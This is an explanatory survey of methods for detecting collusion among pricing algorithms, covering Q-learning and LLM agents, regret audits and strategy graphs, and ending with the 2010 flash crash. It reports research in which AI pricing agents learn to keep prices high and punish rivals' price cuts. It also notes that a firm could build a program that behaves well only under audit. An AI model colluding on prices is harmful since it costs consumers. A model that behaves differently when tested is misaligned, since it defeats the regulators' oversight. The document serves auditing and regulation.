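An ordinary competitor, which cares only about the current round's profit, would charge 1.62 against a rival at 1.81 and 1.54 against a rival at 1.63, so it lowers its price by about 0.08 when its rival cuts by 0.18. If a firm charging 1.81 responds to the same cut by lowering its own price by 0.08, that is enough to make the cut unprofitable for the rival, even though an ordinary competitor would have lowered its price by as much. The rival's loss is therefore weak evidence of punishment unless the firm's response is also larger than this baseline.

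### What happened after forced price cuts

The best-known evidence that programs learn to punish price cuts comes from Calvano and colleagues. In each of the 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs they studied most closely, they forced one program to charge whatever price would earn it the most in a single round. The rival then cut its own price, and both programs gradually raised their prices again, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average.

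Calvano and colleagues also tried cuts of other sizes. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next round whether the forced cut was large or small. Even after a cut of 0.04, the rival therefore lowered its price by about six times as much, while an ordinary competitor would have lowered its price by less than half the cut. Once the program that made the cut was free to choose again, it also lowered its price to about the same level. They argue that this overshooting would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point, but makes sense as punishment.

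Two further results link harsher punishment to higher profits. Across different learning settings, the pairs that responded more harshly to a price cut also tended to earn more (correlation 0.76). When a competitor entered and left the market at random, which reduced profits the most, the punishments were mild and many price cuts were profitable.

The programs never learned to punish a price cut forever. They tried prices at random while learning, so if punishment had been permanent, one of them would soon have set off a price war by accident.

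Den Boer and colleagues objected that these results are mostly averages, which could hide many pairs that behaved differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have largely answered this objection by repeating the test on 1,024 pairs and reporting how many behaved each way. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, on average from 1.775 to about the Nash price, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, the firm that cut its price gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 afterwards. The net loss of 0.173 is a little under 3 percent of what a firm would earn over all rounds at a profit of 0.322 per round, which is close to the original estimate.

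### The same response to a price increase

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. The increase helps the rival, which gains customers. Yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered just as they had after a forced cut.

*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already found that price increases, as well as price cuts, set off price wars. Some of the programs settled on outcomes worse for firms than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them. It is hard to see why firms would want to defend such an outcome.

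Programs that respond to price increases may still be punishing price cuts. A pair could follow a rule that any unexpected price triggers a few rounds of low prices, which would make undercutting costly too. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium. But when programs respond to increases as well, their response to cuts is weaker evidence that they have learned to defend high prices in particular.

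The recovery of prices is even weaker evidence. Once these programs stop learning, each of the 225 possible combinations of past prices always leads to the same next one, so prices must end up either constant or in a repeating cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced all 225 combinations and found that, in 914 pairs of programs, every one led to the same constant prices or cycle. Prices in such a pair will recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found much the same in 92 percent of their sessions, but they interpreted it as programs learning to resume cooperation.

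To see how much of this came from learning, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the programs' tables with random numbers. Prices still returned to their earlier level in 70 percent of trials and took 14 rounds to do so, compared with 99 percent and 5 rounds for trained pairs. Training makes the recovery faster and more reliable, but a recovery alone is not a sign of a learned strategy. The overshooting argument is also less persuasive for these programs. Each state has its own entries in the table, so a small change in price can lead to a very different response even if the program hasn't learned to punish.

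### Cuts that would have paid

A forced cut can be unprofitable even when the high prices are easy to exploit. Den Boer and colleagues show this with two firms that can charge only the Nash price or the monopoly price. Each earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and the other 0.1180. The firms follow these rules:

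- Firm A charges the high price, except that after undercutting B it charges the low price once more.
- Firm B charges the high price, except that after A has undercut it, it charges the low price for a round.

If a researcher forces A to cut its price, A gains 0.0304. Both firms charge the low price in the next round, which costs A 0.1146, and then both return to the high price. The cut loses money for any δ above about 0.27. This price path looks like a short punishment, but A never responds when B undercuts it. B could earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 in every round by charging the low price, so nothing deters B from undercutting.

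Forcing B to cut would have exposed this, so a researcher should at least test each firm in turn. With 15 prices there are far more possibilities to check, including cuts that last several rounds. Calvano and colleagues tried cuts lasting five rounds and found a similar pattern, but a competitor could also vary its price from round to round.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso covered all of these possibilities at once by holding each program's partner fixed and calculating the most profitable sequence of prices against it. Switching to that sequence would have raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning as much as they could against their partner, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

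A longer plan of price cuts can be profitable even when a single cut is not. The test misses this because the forced program returns to its learned strategy after one round, and that strategy may respond poorly to the rival's reaction. Suppose the rival in the 1.81 example always charges 1.63 for one round after being undercut and then returns to 1.81. A competitor that knew this could charge 1.62 when the rival was at 1.81 and 1.54 when the rival was at 1.63. It would earn an average of 0.330 per round after discounting, slightly more than the 0.328 from never cutting. A single cut followed by a return to 1.81 would have lost 0.054.

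This result is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that the average program could have gained 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only a one-round change, after which the program returned to its usual behaviour. But the original paper describes a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, which suggests a complete calculation. Training explains some of the difference, since the average gain fell to 10.4 percent when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until they met the original stopping rule. Five pairs are too few to be conclusive, so the 17.5 percent may not apply to the original programs.

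### Matching programs with strangers

A program that has learned to punish undercutting by its training partner may not punish it by a new rival. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested whether collusion learned in training carries over to a new opponent. They paired frozen programs from separate training runs, and prices fell to the Nash level on average. They attribute this to overfitting, since each program had learned behaviour that worked only with its training partner.

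Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this with 2,000 random pairings. The collusion index on prices fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a drop of 80 percent. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, which suggests that the drop did not occur simply because programs used to different prices were punishing each other.

They also matched the trained programs with a scripted rival that charged a high price until someone undercut it and then charged the Nash price forever. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds and never regained the high price. These programs had evidently not learned that undercutting is dangerous in general, but they may have learned that it was costly with their original partner. The experiments with strangers are therefore better evidence about whether collusion would survive a change of competitor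 than about whether the original pair enforced it.

Whether collusion carries over to new rivals also depends on what the programs can observe. It did carry over when Eschenbaum and colleagues limited the programs' strategies so that they could not adapt so closely to one rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can even keep prices high without reacting to their rivals at all. After a program cuts its price, its own later behaviour makes the cut unprofitable, which Courthoud calls self-punishment. A test that recorded only the rival's response would find no punishment even though the high prices were stable, so the researcher has to record what both programs do after the cut. Programs that punish only themselves would not be colluding in Harrington's sense, because a firm could escape the punishment by replacing its own software.

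### What remains of the case for punishment

Despite the critics' objections, Q-learning programs can learn to punish price cuts. In the two-price market, where den Boer and colleagues could identify every equilibrium, about 43 percent of their pairs learned one that rewards high prices and punishes cuts. Most of these pairs used win-stay lose-shift, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise. Another 53 percent settled on strategies that were not an equilibrium, and some of those pairs also charged high prices. High prices in this experiment therefore came both from learned punishment and from failure to reach an equilibrium.

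*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also uses a market simple enough that researchers can read the programs' strategies. Its Q-learning programs learned to punish price cuts, and the most successful ones learned a win-stay lose-shift strategy.

The result may also extend to more advanced programs. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a method that can choose any price, rather than only those on a short list, and found reward-punishment schemes in the successful simulations. The argument about 225 states does not apply to such programs, but the forced price increase and the matching with strangers could still apply.

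Most of the disagreement is about which price cuts the rival's response has to deter. The programs of Calvano and colleagues made nearly every one-round cut unprofitable, and that result has held up. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a competitor that planned several rounds ahead could still have profited from undercutting them. But it would first have to learn how its rival responds, which two Q-learning programs that have stopped exploring will not do. Their prices can therefore stay high for a long time, but a firm that switched to better software could profit by undercutting its rival.

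### Cloned markets for LLM agents

Forced cuts are harder to interpret with LLM agents because the same prompt can produce a different price each time, so a lower price after a cut may be chance. Earlier work mostly looked for punishment without intervening in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), for example, Fish and colleagues found that agents wrote about avoiding price wars and that their prices followed patterns consistent with reward and punishment. The researchers also restarted agents with altered plans. But Tran and Yu found the same kind of price correlation with an agent told to consider only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish.

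Tran and Yu instead make two copies of a running market, including each agent's history and notes. In one copy, they replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single round. They change nothing in the other. Both copies use the same random seeds, which determine which of its possible answers a model gives. The agents' answers should be identical until the forced cut changes what they see, so any later difference comes from the cut.

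The seeds do not always make copies of a model give the same answer. When Tran and Yu compared copies without forcing a price cut, the answers matched in 94 to 98 percent of cases for models run on their own computers, but in only 23 to 45 percent for models accessed through OpenAI's online service. This makes the OpenAI results less precise but should not bias them.

One of the three kinds of check added uses placebos, which are agents that cannot collude, such as a lone trader or an agent that gives no weight to future profit. If a placebo also produces an outcome that looks collusive, that outcome must have a cause other than collusion.

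They also multiplied all costs and prices by ten. This only changes the currency unit, so firms that understand their market should charge ten times as much and keep the same collusion index. One small model had learned to charge cost plus about 0.5, which is close to the Nash price when the cost is 1. When the cost was 10, it charged about 10.5, far below the new Nash price of 14.73, which showed that its apparently competitive prices had come from a fixed markup.

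Finally, Tran and Yu tested agents that should punish, to check that the method could detect them. A model instructed to answer cuts with low prices lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of the cut. Q-learning programs lowered theirs by 1.3, and the cut lost money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say this kind of program has no punishment mechanism. Tran and Yu can still use it as a known punisher because they test only whether the response to a one-round cut exceeds the baseline and makes the cut unprofitable, whatever rule produced it.

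### Equal profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward the actions that earned it more. Some trained against a rival that copied their last price. Others trained against a rival that undercut them in about half the rounds. The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table gives the results of one training run of each kind, with the effect of a cut measured in rounds of Nash profit:

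| Training rival | Index on prices | Profit relative to Nash | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Effect on the cutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the model's last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Often undercut the model | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Both pairs charged twice their cost, slightly more than the monopoly price, and an outsider who saw only prices and profits could not have told them apart. But only the models that had trained against the undercutting rival matched a price cut. The others had learned not to undercut, because their training rival would have copied the cut, but they had never faced a cut themselves.

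The enforcement was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, and cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even when the other model matched them. The high starting price helps explain why. Under the demand formula, a cut from 2.00 to 1.80 raises the cutter's profit by 0.088. If the rival matches it for one round while the cutter returns to 2.00, the cutter loses 0.092 after discounting. A 10 percent cut therefore nearly breaks even.

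None of the language models learned on its own to start a price war, which would have stopped the rival's undercutting and earned more than matching the rival's price. The main model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses per training run, so it had almost no chance to learn that price wars worked. Most Q-learning programs did learn to start one because they try every price at random, but they needed about 30 times as much experience.

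Language models without this training rarely punished price cuts either. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only one, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did so. It lowered its price by 1.01 for each unit of a rival's cut, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary competitor. Qwen3-32B also responded more strongly than an ordinary competitor, but it did so even when future profit did not count, so Tran and Yu did not consider this punishment. Although the GPT-5.2 agent punished cuts, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level.

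These results come from a small set of models. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's latest, and Tran and Yu did not test the leading models of other companies. They also forced price cuts for only one round at a time, so they would have missed an agent that punished only repeated undercutting.

### Several tests for an electricity market

A high price can have both a structural cause and a strategic one. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) examines this in a simulated power grid with four generators. A learning program ran each generator and could see that generator's sales and profit and the prices across the grid, but not its rivals' bids. When a power line is full, a nearby generator may be the only one able to supply more electricity, so it can charge a high price without help from its competitors.

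The researchers trained the programs in 18 versions of the market and selected three in which prices were above the competitive level but reasonably suited to testing. They then applied three criteria:

- If one generator starts bidding to maximise its immediate profit, the others should lower their bids enough to hurt it, and later raise them again.
- If the researchers retrain the programs with little memory and little concern for future profit, they should find it harder to coordinate.
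- If every generator in turn keeps switching to its most profitable immediate bid, profits should rise at first and then fall below their original level.

Two markets with low demand met all three criteria. In one, all the other generators responded to the deviation. In the other, two generators punished it and a third did not, perhaps because their response was enough. In the market with higher demand, the deviating generator kept its extra profit, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices there to the limits of the grid. Because they chose markets that looked suspicious, two out of three is weak evidence of how common collusion would be.

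The criteria also differ in how informative they are, and most of the evidence for collusion comes from the forced deviation. Retraining did not consistently lower bids even in the two low-demand markets, which suggests that the grid was keeping prices up there as well. The researchers counted the criterion as met because the programs no longer punished deviations, but a program with very little memory may be unable to respond to a deviation for any reason, including ordinary competition. Reducing only the concern for future profit, as Tran and Yu did with some of their placebos, would have been more informative. The drop in profits under the third criterion is even weaker evidence, because competition tends to lower profits from any starting point above the Nash level.

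### What an investigator would need

To run a forced-deviation test properly, an investigator needs working copies of the agents as the firms use them. A copy of a Q-learning program must include its learned table, and a copy of an LLM agent must include the exact model version, the prompts, and the agent's history and notes. If a firm rents its model, the investigator may also need the developer's help to run that version and control its random seeds. A copy that keeps learning during the test is harder to interpret, because its response may change from one forced cut to the next.

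The investigator also has to control market conditions. After a single price cut in a real shop, the investigator cannot observe what the rival would have charged without it, and costs or demand may change in the same week. For agents that an investigator cannot copy where they operate, Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of the market or comparing forced cuts across similar markets, though the comparison would give less precise results. A replica depends on the investigator's estimates of costs and demand. If it gives the agents prices or sales unlike any they have encountered before, they may respond differently than they would in the real market.

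Finally, the investigator needs to calculate how an ordinary competitor in that market would respond to a price cut. The 0.43 in the example applies to one cut in one model of demand, and the figure could be much higher or lower in another market. If the investigator's demand estimate makes this baseline too low, ordinary competition will look like punishment, and a baseline that is too high can hide real punishment.

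## Auditing an algorithm from its records or its answers

An auditor who cannot run the agents in a copy of their market may still be able to demand a firm's records or ask what price its program would set in a given situation. In 2018, Harrington proposed using such powers. The law could ban certain pricing rules outright, because an auditor can inspect a program's strategy but not a manager's. An auditor would look for a banned rule by reading the code, or by entering invented data and recording the prices the program sets.

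Deciding which rules to ban is difficult. In the example of the two booksellers, Harrington would ban any rule that makes a seller's price depend on its rival's past prices, but accepts that this would not be the right ban in a real market, where competing firms also have good reasons to respond to each other. Harrington proposes judging a ban by the chance that it catches a collusive program, divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. A ban that caught 80 percent of collusive programs and 10 percent of competitive ones would have a ratio of 8. If it caught 40 percent of the competitive ones, the ratio would fall to 2.

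A ban on using rivals' prices would also miss the self-punishing programs that Courthoud studied, which saw only their own past prices.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, raise practical objections to both reading a program's code and testing it on invented data. Reading code reveals little about a neural network, takes a lot of expert time, and may expose trade secrets. Invented data can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a program will meet, and a firm could design its program to behave well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. They propose auditing the data a program records while setting real prices.

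### The regret audit

The audit defines a seller as not colluding if it charges roughly the most profitable price given what its rivals and customers are doing at the time. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid punishment by its rivals gives up profit in the current round, and this loss should appear in its records.

Hartline and colleagues measure the lost profit as calibrated regret:

R = the largest possible average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p]

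Here p is the price the seller charged in a round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged 1.80, charge 1.65 instead". The average is over all rounds, and the auditor uses the rule that would have earned the seller the most.

Hartline and colleagues show that a simpler measure, which compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price, is too lenient. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and customers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The first seller can recognise customers who value both products at less than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. Under their demand model, it earns about 0.178 per customer, and no single price would earn more than about 0.177. But it would earn about 0.191 if it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and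 calibrated regret detects this missed profit.

For each round, the seller has to record the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which its program would have chosen each available price. The auditor does not need the program's code or the rivals' prices. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices, since the records show sales at only one price per round. For the price the seller charged, the estimate is the quantity sold divided by the probability of choosing that price. For every other price, the estimate is zero. These estimates are far off in any single round but correct on average.

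This works only if the program tries each price occasionally. A firm can add such trials to any program by having it pick a price at random in a small share of rounds.

### An example with three prices

Suppose a seller in the logit duopoly has a cost of 1 and can charge 1.50, 1.65 or 1.80. Its program normally charges 1.80 but picks one of the three prices at random in 15 percent of rounds, so it charges 1.80 in 90 percent of rounds and each of the other prices in 5 percent. Its rival always charges 1.80.

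| Price | Share of rounds | Average sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 5% | 0.696 | 0.3481 |
| 1.65 | 5% | 0.557 | 0.3620 |
| 1.80 | 90% | 0.408 | 0.3266 |

In the 5 percent of rounds when the seller charges 1.65, the auditor divides the seller's sales of 0.557 by 0.05, which gives an estimate of 11.14. The estimate is zero in the other 95 percent of rounds, so it averages 0.557, which equals the seller's sales at that price.

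The best rule replaces both other prices with 1.65. The calibrated regret is 0.90 × 0.0354 + 0.05 × 0.0139, or about 0.033. If the rival charged 1.50 instead, and the seller charged 1.50 in 90 percent of rounds, the seller's regret would be only 0.0044, all from the random trials.

To decide whether the seller passes, the auditor chooses a target level of regret, r, and adds a margin of error to the estimate. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r. With the same probabilities in every round, the margin is

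k × p̄ × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T)

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, π the smallest probability, α the accepted chance of error and T the number of rounds. A seller with too few records therefore fails, whether or not it is colluding.

The audit needs an enormous amount of data. With an r of 0.01 and an α of 5 percent, the margin after 10,000 rounds would be 3.9, more than twice the highest price. The competitive seller could expect to pass only after about 620 million rounds, which would take almost 20 years if it set a new price every second. More random trials would reduce the number of rounds needed, but they would also lower the seller's profit and raise its regret.

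Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, accept that the audit needs a lot of data and suits online markets with very frequent sales. In their simulation, each program chose among 19 prices, picked one at random in 1 percent of rounds, and ran for a million rounds. They compared the estimated regret directly with a threshold, without adding a confidence margin. At 95 percent confidence, that margin would have been about 150, too large for any seller to pass.

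### Prices the seller never charges

The main purpose of the 2025 paper was to audit sellers that never charge certain prices, such as a shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00. For a price the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it does charge, or the highest possible amount if there is no lower one. Demand falls as the price rises, so these are the largest sales consistent with the records, and the paper calls the resulting regret pessimistic regret.

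This assumption makes little difference to the shop that avoids 3.00, since it adds at most a cent of profit per sale, but it matters a lot for a seller that never tries substantially higher prices. If the competitive seller above always charged 1.50, the auditor would assume that it could sell just as much at 1.80, estimate its regret at 0.14, and fail the seller. The refinement lets sellers skip some prices, but they still have to experiment enough to show that they are not passing up profit.

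The 2025 paper also considers firms that keep no record of probabilities. If a program changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate those probabilities from how often it charged each price over a period. Hartline and colleagues do not yet have a test for whether a program changes slowly enough.

### Costs and the length of a round

Because the auditor may not know the seller's cost, the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret. In the three-price example, a seller with a cost of 1.24 would do best by charging 1.80, and its regret would be only 0.0024. If the auditor considers a cost of 1.24 plausible, the seller whose actual cost is 1 passes.

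This also happened in the 2025 simulation. Two Q-learning programs without memory usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor thought the cost could be 0.3. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating costs separately, and suggest that suppliers of pricing software could record the costs their customers enter.

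The result can also depend on what counts as a round. If a rival responds to a price cut in the next round, the extra profit a seller could have made by cutting its price counts as regret, which is how the audit detects a seller deterred by the threat of punishment. If the rival responds within the same round, the recorded sales already reflect that response and the cut looks unprofitable. Some German petrol stations matched price cuts within five minutes, so daily records could make a station deterred by such matching appear to have no regret.

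Short rounds can produce the opposite error. In Brown and MacKay's example, the slow firm charges 1.50 and its faster rival charges 1.25. If the rival's price stayed at 1.25, the slow firm could raise its profit from 1.125 to 1.266 by cutting its price to 1.125. An audit with short rounds would count the difference as regret, even though the rival's response would make the cut unprofitable and neither firm is punishing the other.

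### Low regret and high prices

A seller can have low regret while prices are high. According to Hartline and colleagues, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues constructed a market in which one seller used a program that eliminates calibrated regret, and the other chose a strategy that led the first to charge high prices. The first seller was doing as well as it could given the other's strategy, and neither threatened the other.

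According to the 2025 paper, the second seller would fail the audit. If both sellers eliminated their calibrated regret, their prices would approach a correlated equilibrium, in which neither can gain by replacing any of its prices, given what that price reveals about its rival's. They therefore could not keep earning more than the best such equilibrium allows. This is a good answer if the auditor examines every seller, but one seller passing shows little about the market. The audit also guarantees competitive prices only as regret approaches zero. With a fixed regret threshold, some high prices could still pass, and halving the threshold quadruples the data needed.

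Sellers can also fail the audit without colluding if their software is bad at finding profitable prices. Hartline and colleagues are not very worried about this because good software exists and a firm has no business reason to use software that loses it money. This is a reasonable rule for firms, but high regret is still weak evidence of collusion.

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) use the same approach to argue against some current regulation, which would stop programs from passing information to each other through their behaviour. They prove that, for a broad class of learning programs, there are games in which programs without calibrated regret cannot avoid producing such information. A complete ban could therefore exclude programs that would pass the audit. But the proof relies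 on specially constructed games, and the paper cites other work in which similar programs settle on the Nash price, where the information would be worthless, so the ban and the audit may rarely conflict in ordinary pricing markets.

### Retraining one program against its rival

Calibrated regret is calculated one round at a time, so it doesn't measure what a seller could gain from a longer plan. Courthoud proposed a test that measures this. After two Q-learning programs have settled, the researcher freezes one and makes the other explore again. If the retrained program finds a way to earn more, Courthoud takes this as a sign that the pair had been colluding.

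The retrained program earned more, both in the market of Calvano and colleagues and in the version where programs saw only their own prices. It found no improvement against a rival that always charged the Nash price. This comparison is of limited use, because charging the Nash price is by definition a best response to such a rival. A better comparison would use two programs that had learned to compete, since their strategies might also contain mistakes.

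The test measures whether a strategy can be exploited, not whether it is collusive. If two programs enforced high prices so well that neither could gain by changing its strategy, retraining would find no improvement. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their pairs had reached this point, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found far fewer. Programs that charge high prices only because they stopped experimenting too soon would fail the test, since a retrained program would discover that undercutting is profitable.

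Retraining is also impractical in a real market, as Courthoud acknowledges. The firm would lose money while its program experimented, and all its rivals would have to stop learning in the meantime.

Courthoud therefore tried to obtain the same information from one program's records. While learning, a program sometimes charges a price it would not normally choose, and its records show the profit and what happened next, so each of these trials is a small natural experiment. Courthoud took the most recent observation for every combination of past prices and new price, calculated the best strategy from these observations, and ran it against the actual rival.

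The new strategies charged lower prices, as one would expect if the programs had been colluding. Profits seemed to rise when the programs saw only their own prices, though the results were noisy, and did not rise significantly in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Courthoud suspects that the strategy overfitted to noise in the data. This may be hard to fix, because adding older observations would reduce the noise, but they describe a rival that has since changed its behaviour. Lower prices without higher profits are weak evidence that the original program was forgoing profit.

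### Mapping what a program would do

An auditor who can query frozen programs does not need to retrain them. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) query each program for the price it would charge after every possible combination of past prices. They then build a strategy graph by drawing an arrow from each combination, or state, to the one that follows it. They use the term "attractor" for the constant prices or repeating cycle where the arrows end up.

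In their smallest example, two firms in the logit duopoly can charge the Nash price, the monopoly price or the price halfway between. Each remembers only the last round, so there are nine states. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine lead straight to both firms charging the Nash price. In a collusive one, both firms keep charging the monopoly price once they have reached it. Every other state leads first to a punishment round, in which both charge the Nash price, and then back to the monopoly price.

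Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this detour with betweenness. The betweenness of a state is the number of states whose path to the attractor passes through it, including its own. They take the highest value outside the attractor:

| | Competitive | Collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 |
| States leading directly to the attractor | 9 | 2 |
| Average steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 |

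Both counts of direct routes include the attractor itself, which leads back to itself.

They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices and 225 states, using discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The collusion index on profits had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with the number of direct routes to the attractor, and 0.57 with the average number of steps. These correlations are fairly strong, but one of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in the index. Some of the correlation also comes from comparing programs with high discount factors to programs with low ones. The correlation for betweenness was only 0.27 among programs with a discount factor of 0.5, but 0.73 among those with a discount factor of 0.95.

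The results were similar for a different learning algorithm with five prices. They mostly held when the researchers added programs matched with strangers, although the correlation for the number of steps fell to 0.18.

The method misses permanent punishment. If both firms charge the Nash price forever after a price cut, almost every state leads to the Nash price, and the high price is in a separate part of the graph. Eschenbaum and Meylahn examine only the largest connected part, so such a pair looks competitive. They classified 28 of the 101 equilibria in the three-price market as competitive, but 27 of these contained a high price sustained by permanent punishment. When they measured collusion by the highest-priced attractor instead, its correlation with betweenness fell from 0.94 to 0.02.

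This is a serious weakness if people write the rules, since permanent punishment is easy to program. It matters less for Q-learning, which rarely produces strategies that punish permanently.

High betweenness does not prove punishment either. The measure uses only the arrows, not the prices, so the bottleneck could be a state with high prices or an arbitrary response to a situation the program rarely encountered. An auditor who has queried the programs also knows their prices and can at least check whether the detour passes through lower ones. Even if it does, the programs may start a price war after any unexpected price, including an increase, as many did in the previous section's experiments. Eschenbaum and Meylahn recommend the graph as a screen and have no cut-off that would work in every market.

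### Comparing prices with simulated competition

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) suggest a test that needs only prices. They simulated two firms that each choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of a Q-learning program. When each firm chose these settings independently to maximise its own profit, the firms ended up with programs that explored in about 28 percent of rounds, and prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. They argue that steady high prices or clean price cycles are therefore a sign that the designers coordinated their settings.

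To check this in a market, they propose comparing its prices with simulated ones using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each price, the test compares the share of observations at or below it in the two sets of data, and takes the largest difference:

D = max |F₁(p) − F₂(p)|

If 60 percent of real prices and 85 percent of simulated prices were at or below 3, D would be at least 0.25. A large D means the two sets of prices probably came from different processes.

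Identifying those processes is much harder. The simulated prices are a fair comparison only if the firms use Q-learning in a market like the simulated one. A firm that always charged the Nash price would also fail to match the noisy baseline. The test ignores the order of prices, so a regular cycle through four prices looks the same as a random mixture of them. The usual significance levels also assume independent observations, but today's price often depends on yesterday's. Carissimo and colleagues outline the procedure but do not report how often it would be wrong.

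### Which methods could work on LLM agents

The methods need different kinds of access and fail in different ways:

| Method | Access | Main assumption | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning certain rules | Code, or answers to queries | Collusive rules are recognisable | Programs can collude without the banned rule |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and probabilities | The plausible range of costs is narrow | Needs vast amounts of data |
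| Retraining | The program and its frozen rivals | Collusion can be exploited | Misses well-enforced collusion |
| Retraining on records | One program's learning history | Recent trials reflect the rival's current behaviour | Noisy profit estimates |
| Strategy graph | Answers from every firm's program | Few states and one fixed answer in each | Misses permanent punishment |
| Price distributions | Prices and a simulation | Firms use the simulated kind of program | Harmless differences look suspicious |

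Both assumptions behind the strategy graph fail for an LLM agent. With n firms, m prices and a memory of l rounds, there are m to the power n × l states. Two firms with 15 prices have 225 states if they remember one round and 50,625 if they remember two. The agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues could see up to 100 rounds, which would give about 10²³⁵ states even with two firms and 15 prices. They also read plans written in ordinary language, so the same price history can lead to different prices if the plans differ.

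An auditor could query a sample of histories and plans, but might miss the few that trigger a punishment. Grouping histories by the last pair of prices would bring the number of states back to 225, but each group would mix situations in which the agent behaves differently. The model can also give different answers to identical text. Each state would then have several possible next states with different probabilities, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn's measures are not designed to handle.

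The regret audit is easier to adapt because it doesn't require a list of states. A firm could replace the model's price with a random one in a known share of rounds, which would give the auditor the necessary probabilities. But if the audit needed as much data as in the three-price example, the firm would have to call the model hundreds of millions of times before even a competitive agent could pass.

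## Reconstructing flash crashes from order records across markets

Trading programs can together make prices collapse even if each follows a sensible rule and would pass an audit for collusion. Investigators can trace how a crash happened by reconstructing it order by order from exchange records. They find many agents moving together, which is different from finding high prices or a threat of punishment. Programs that learn to collude by holding back their orders earn more, whereas the firm whose order probably set off the flash crash of 6 May 2010 was among those that lost money.

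### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released its main findings in September 2010.

Share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The sale hedged shares the company already owned. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

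Such a rule sells faster when other people trade more. The program would sell 1,800 contracts if 20,000 had traded in the previous minute, and 7,200 if 80,000 had. During the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the report's finding that the high-frequency traders built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, so they added much volume but absorbed very little of the selling. The fund company's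 program could not distinguish this volume from new buying.

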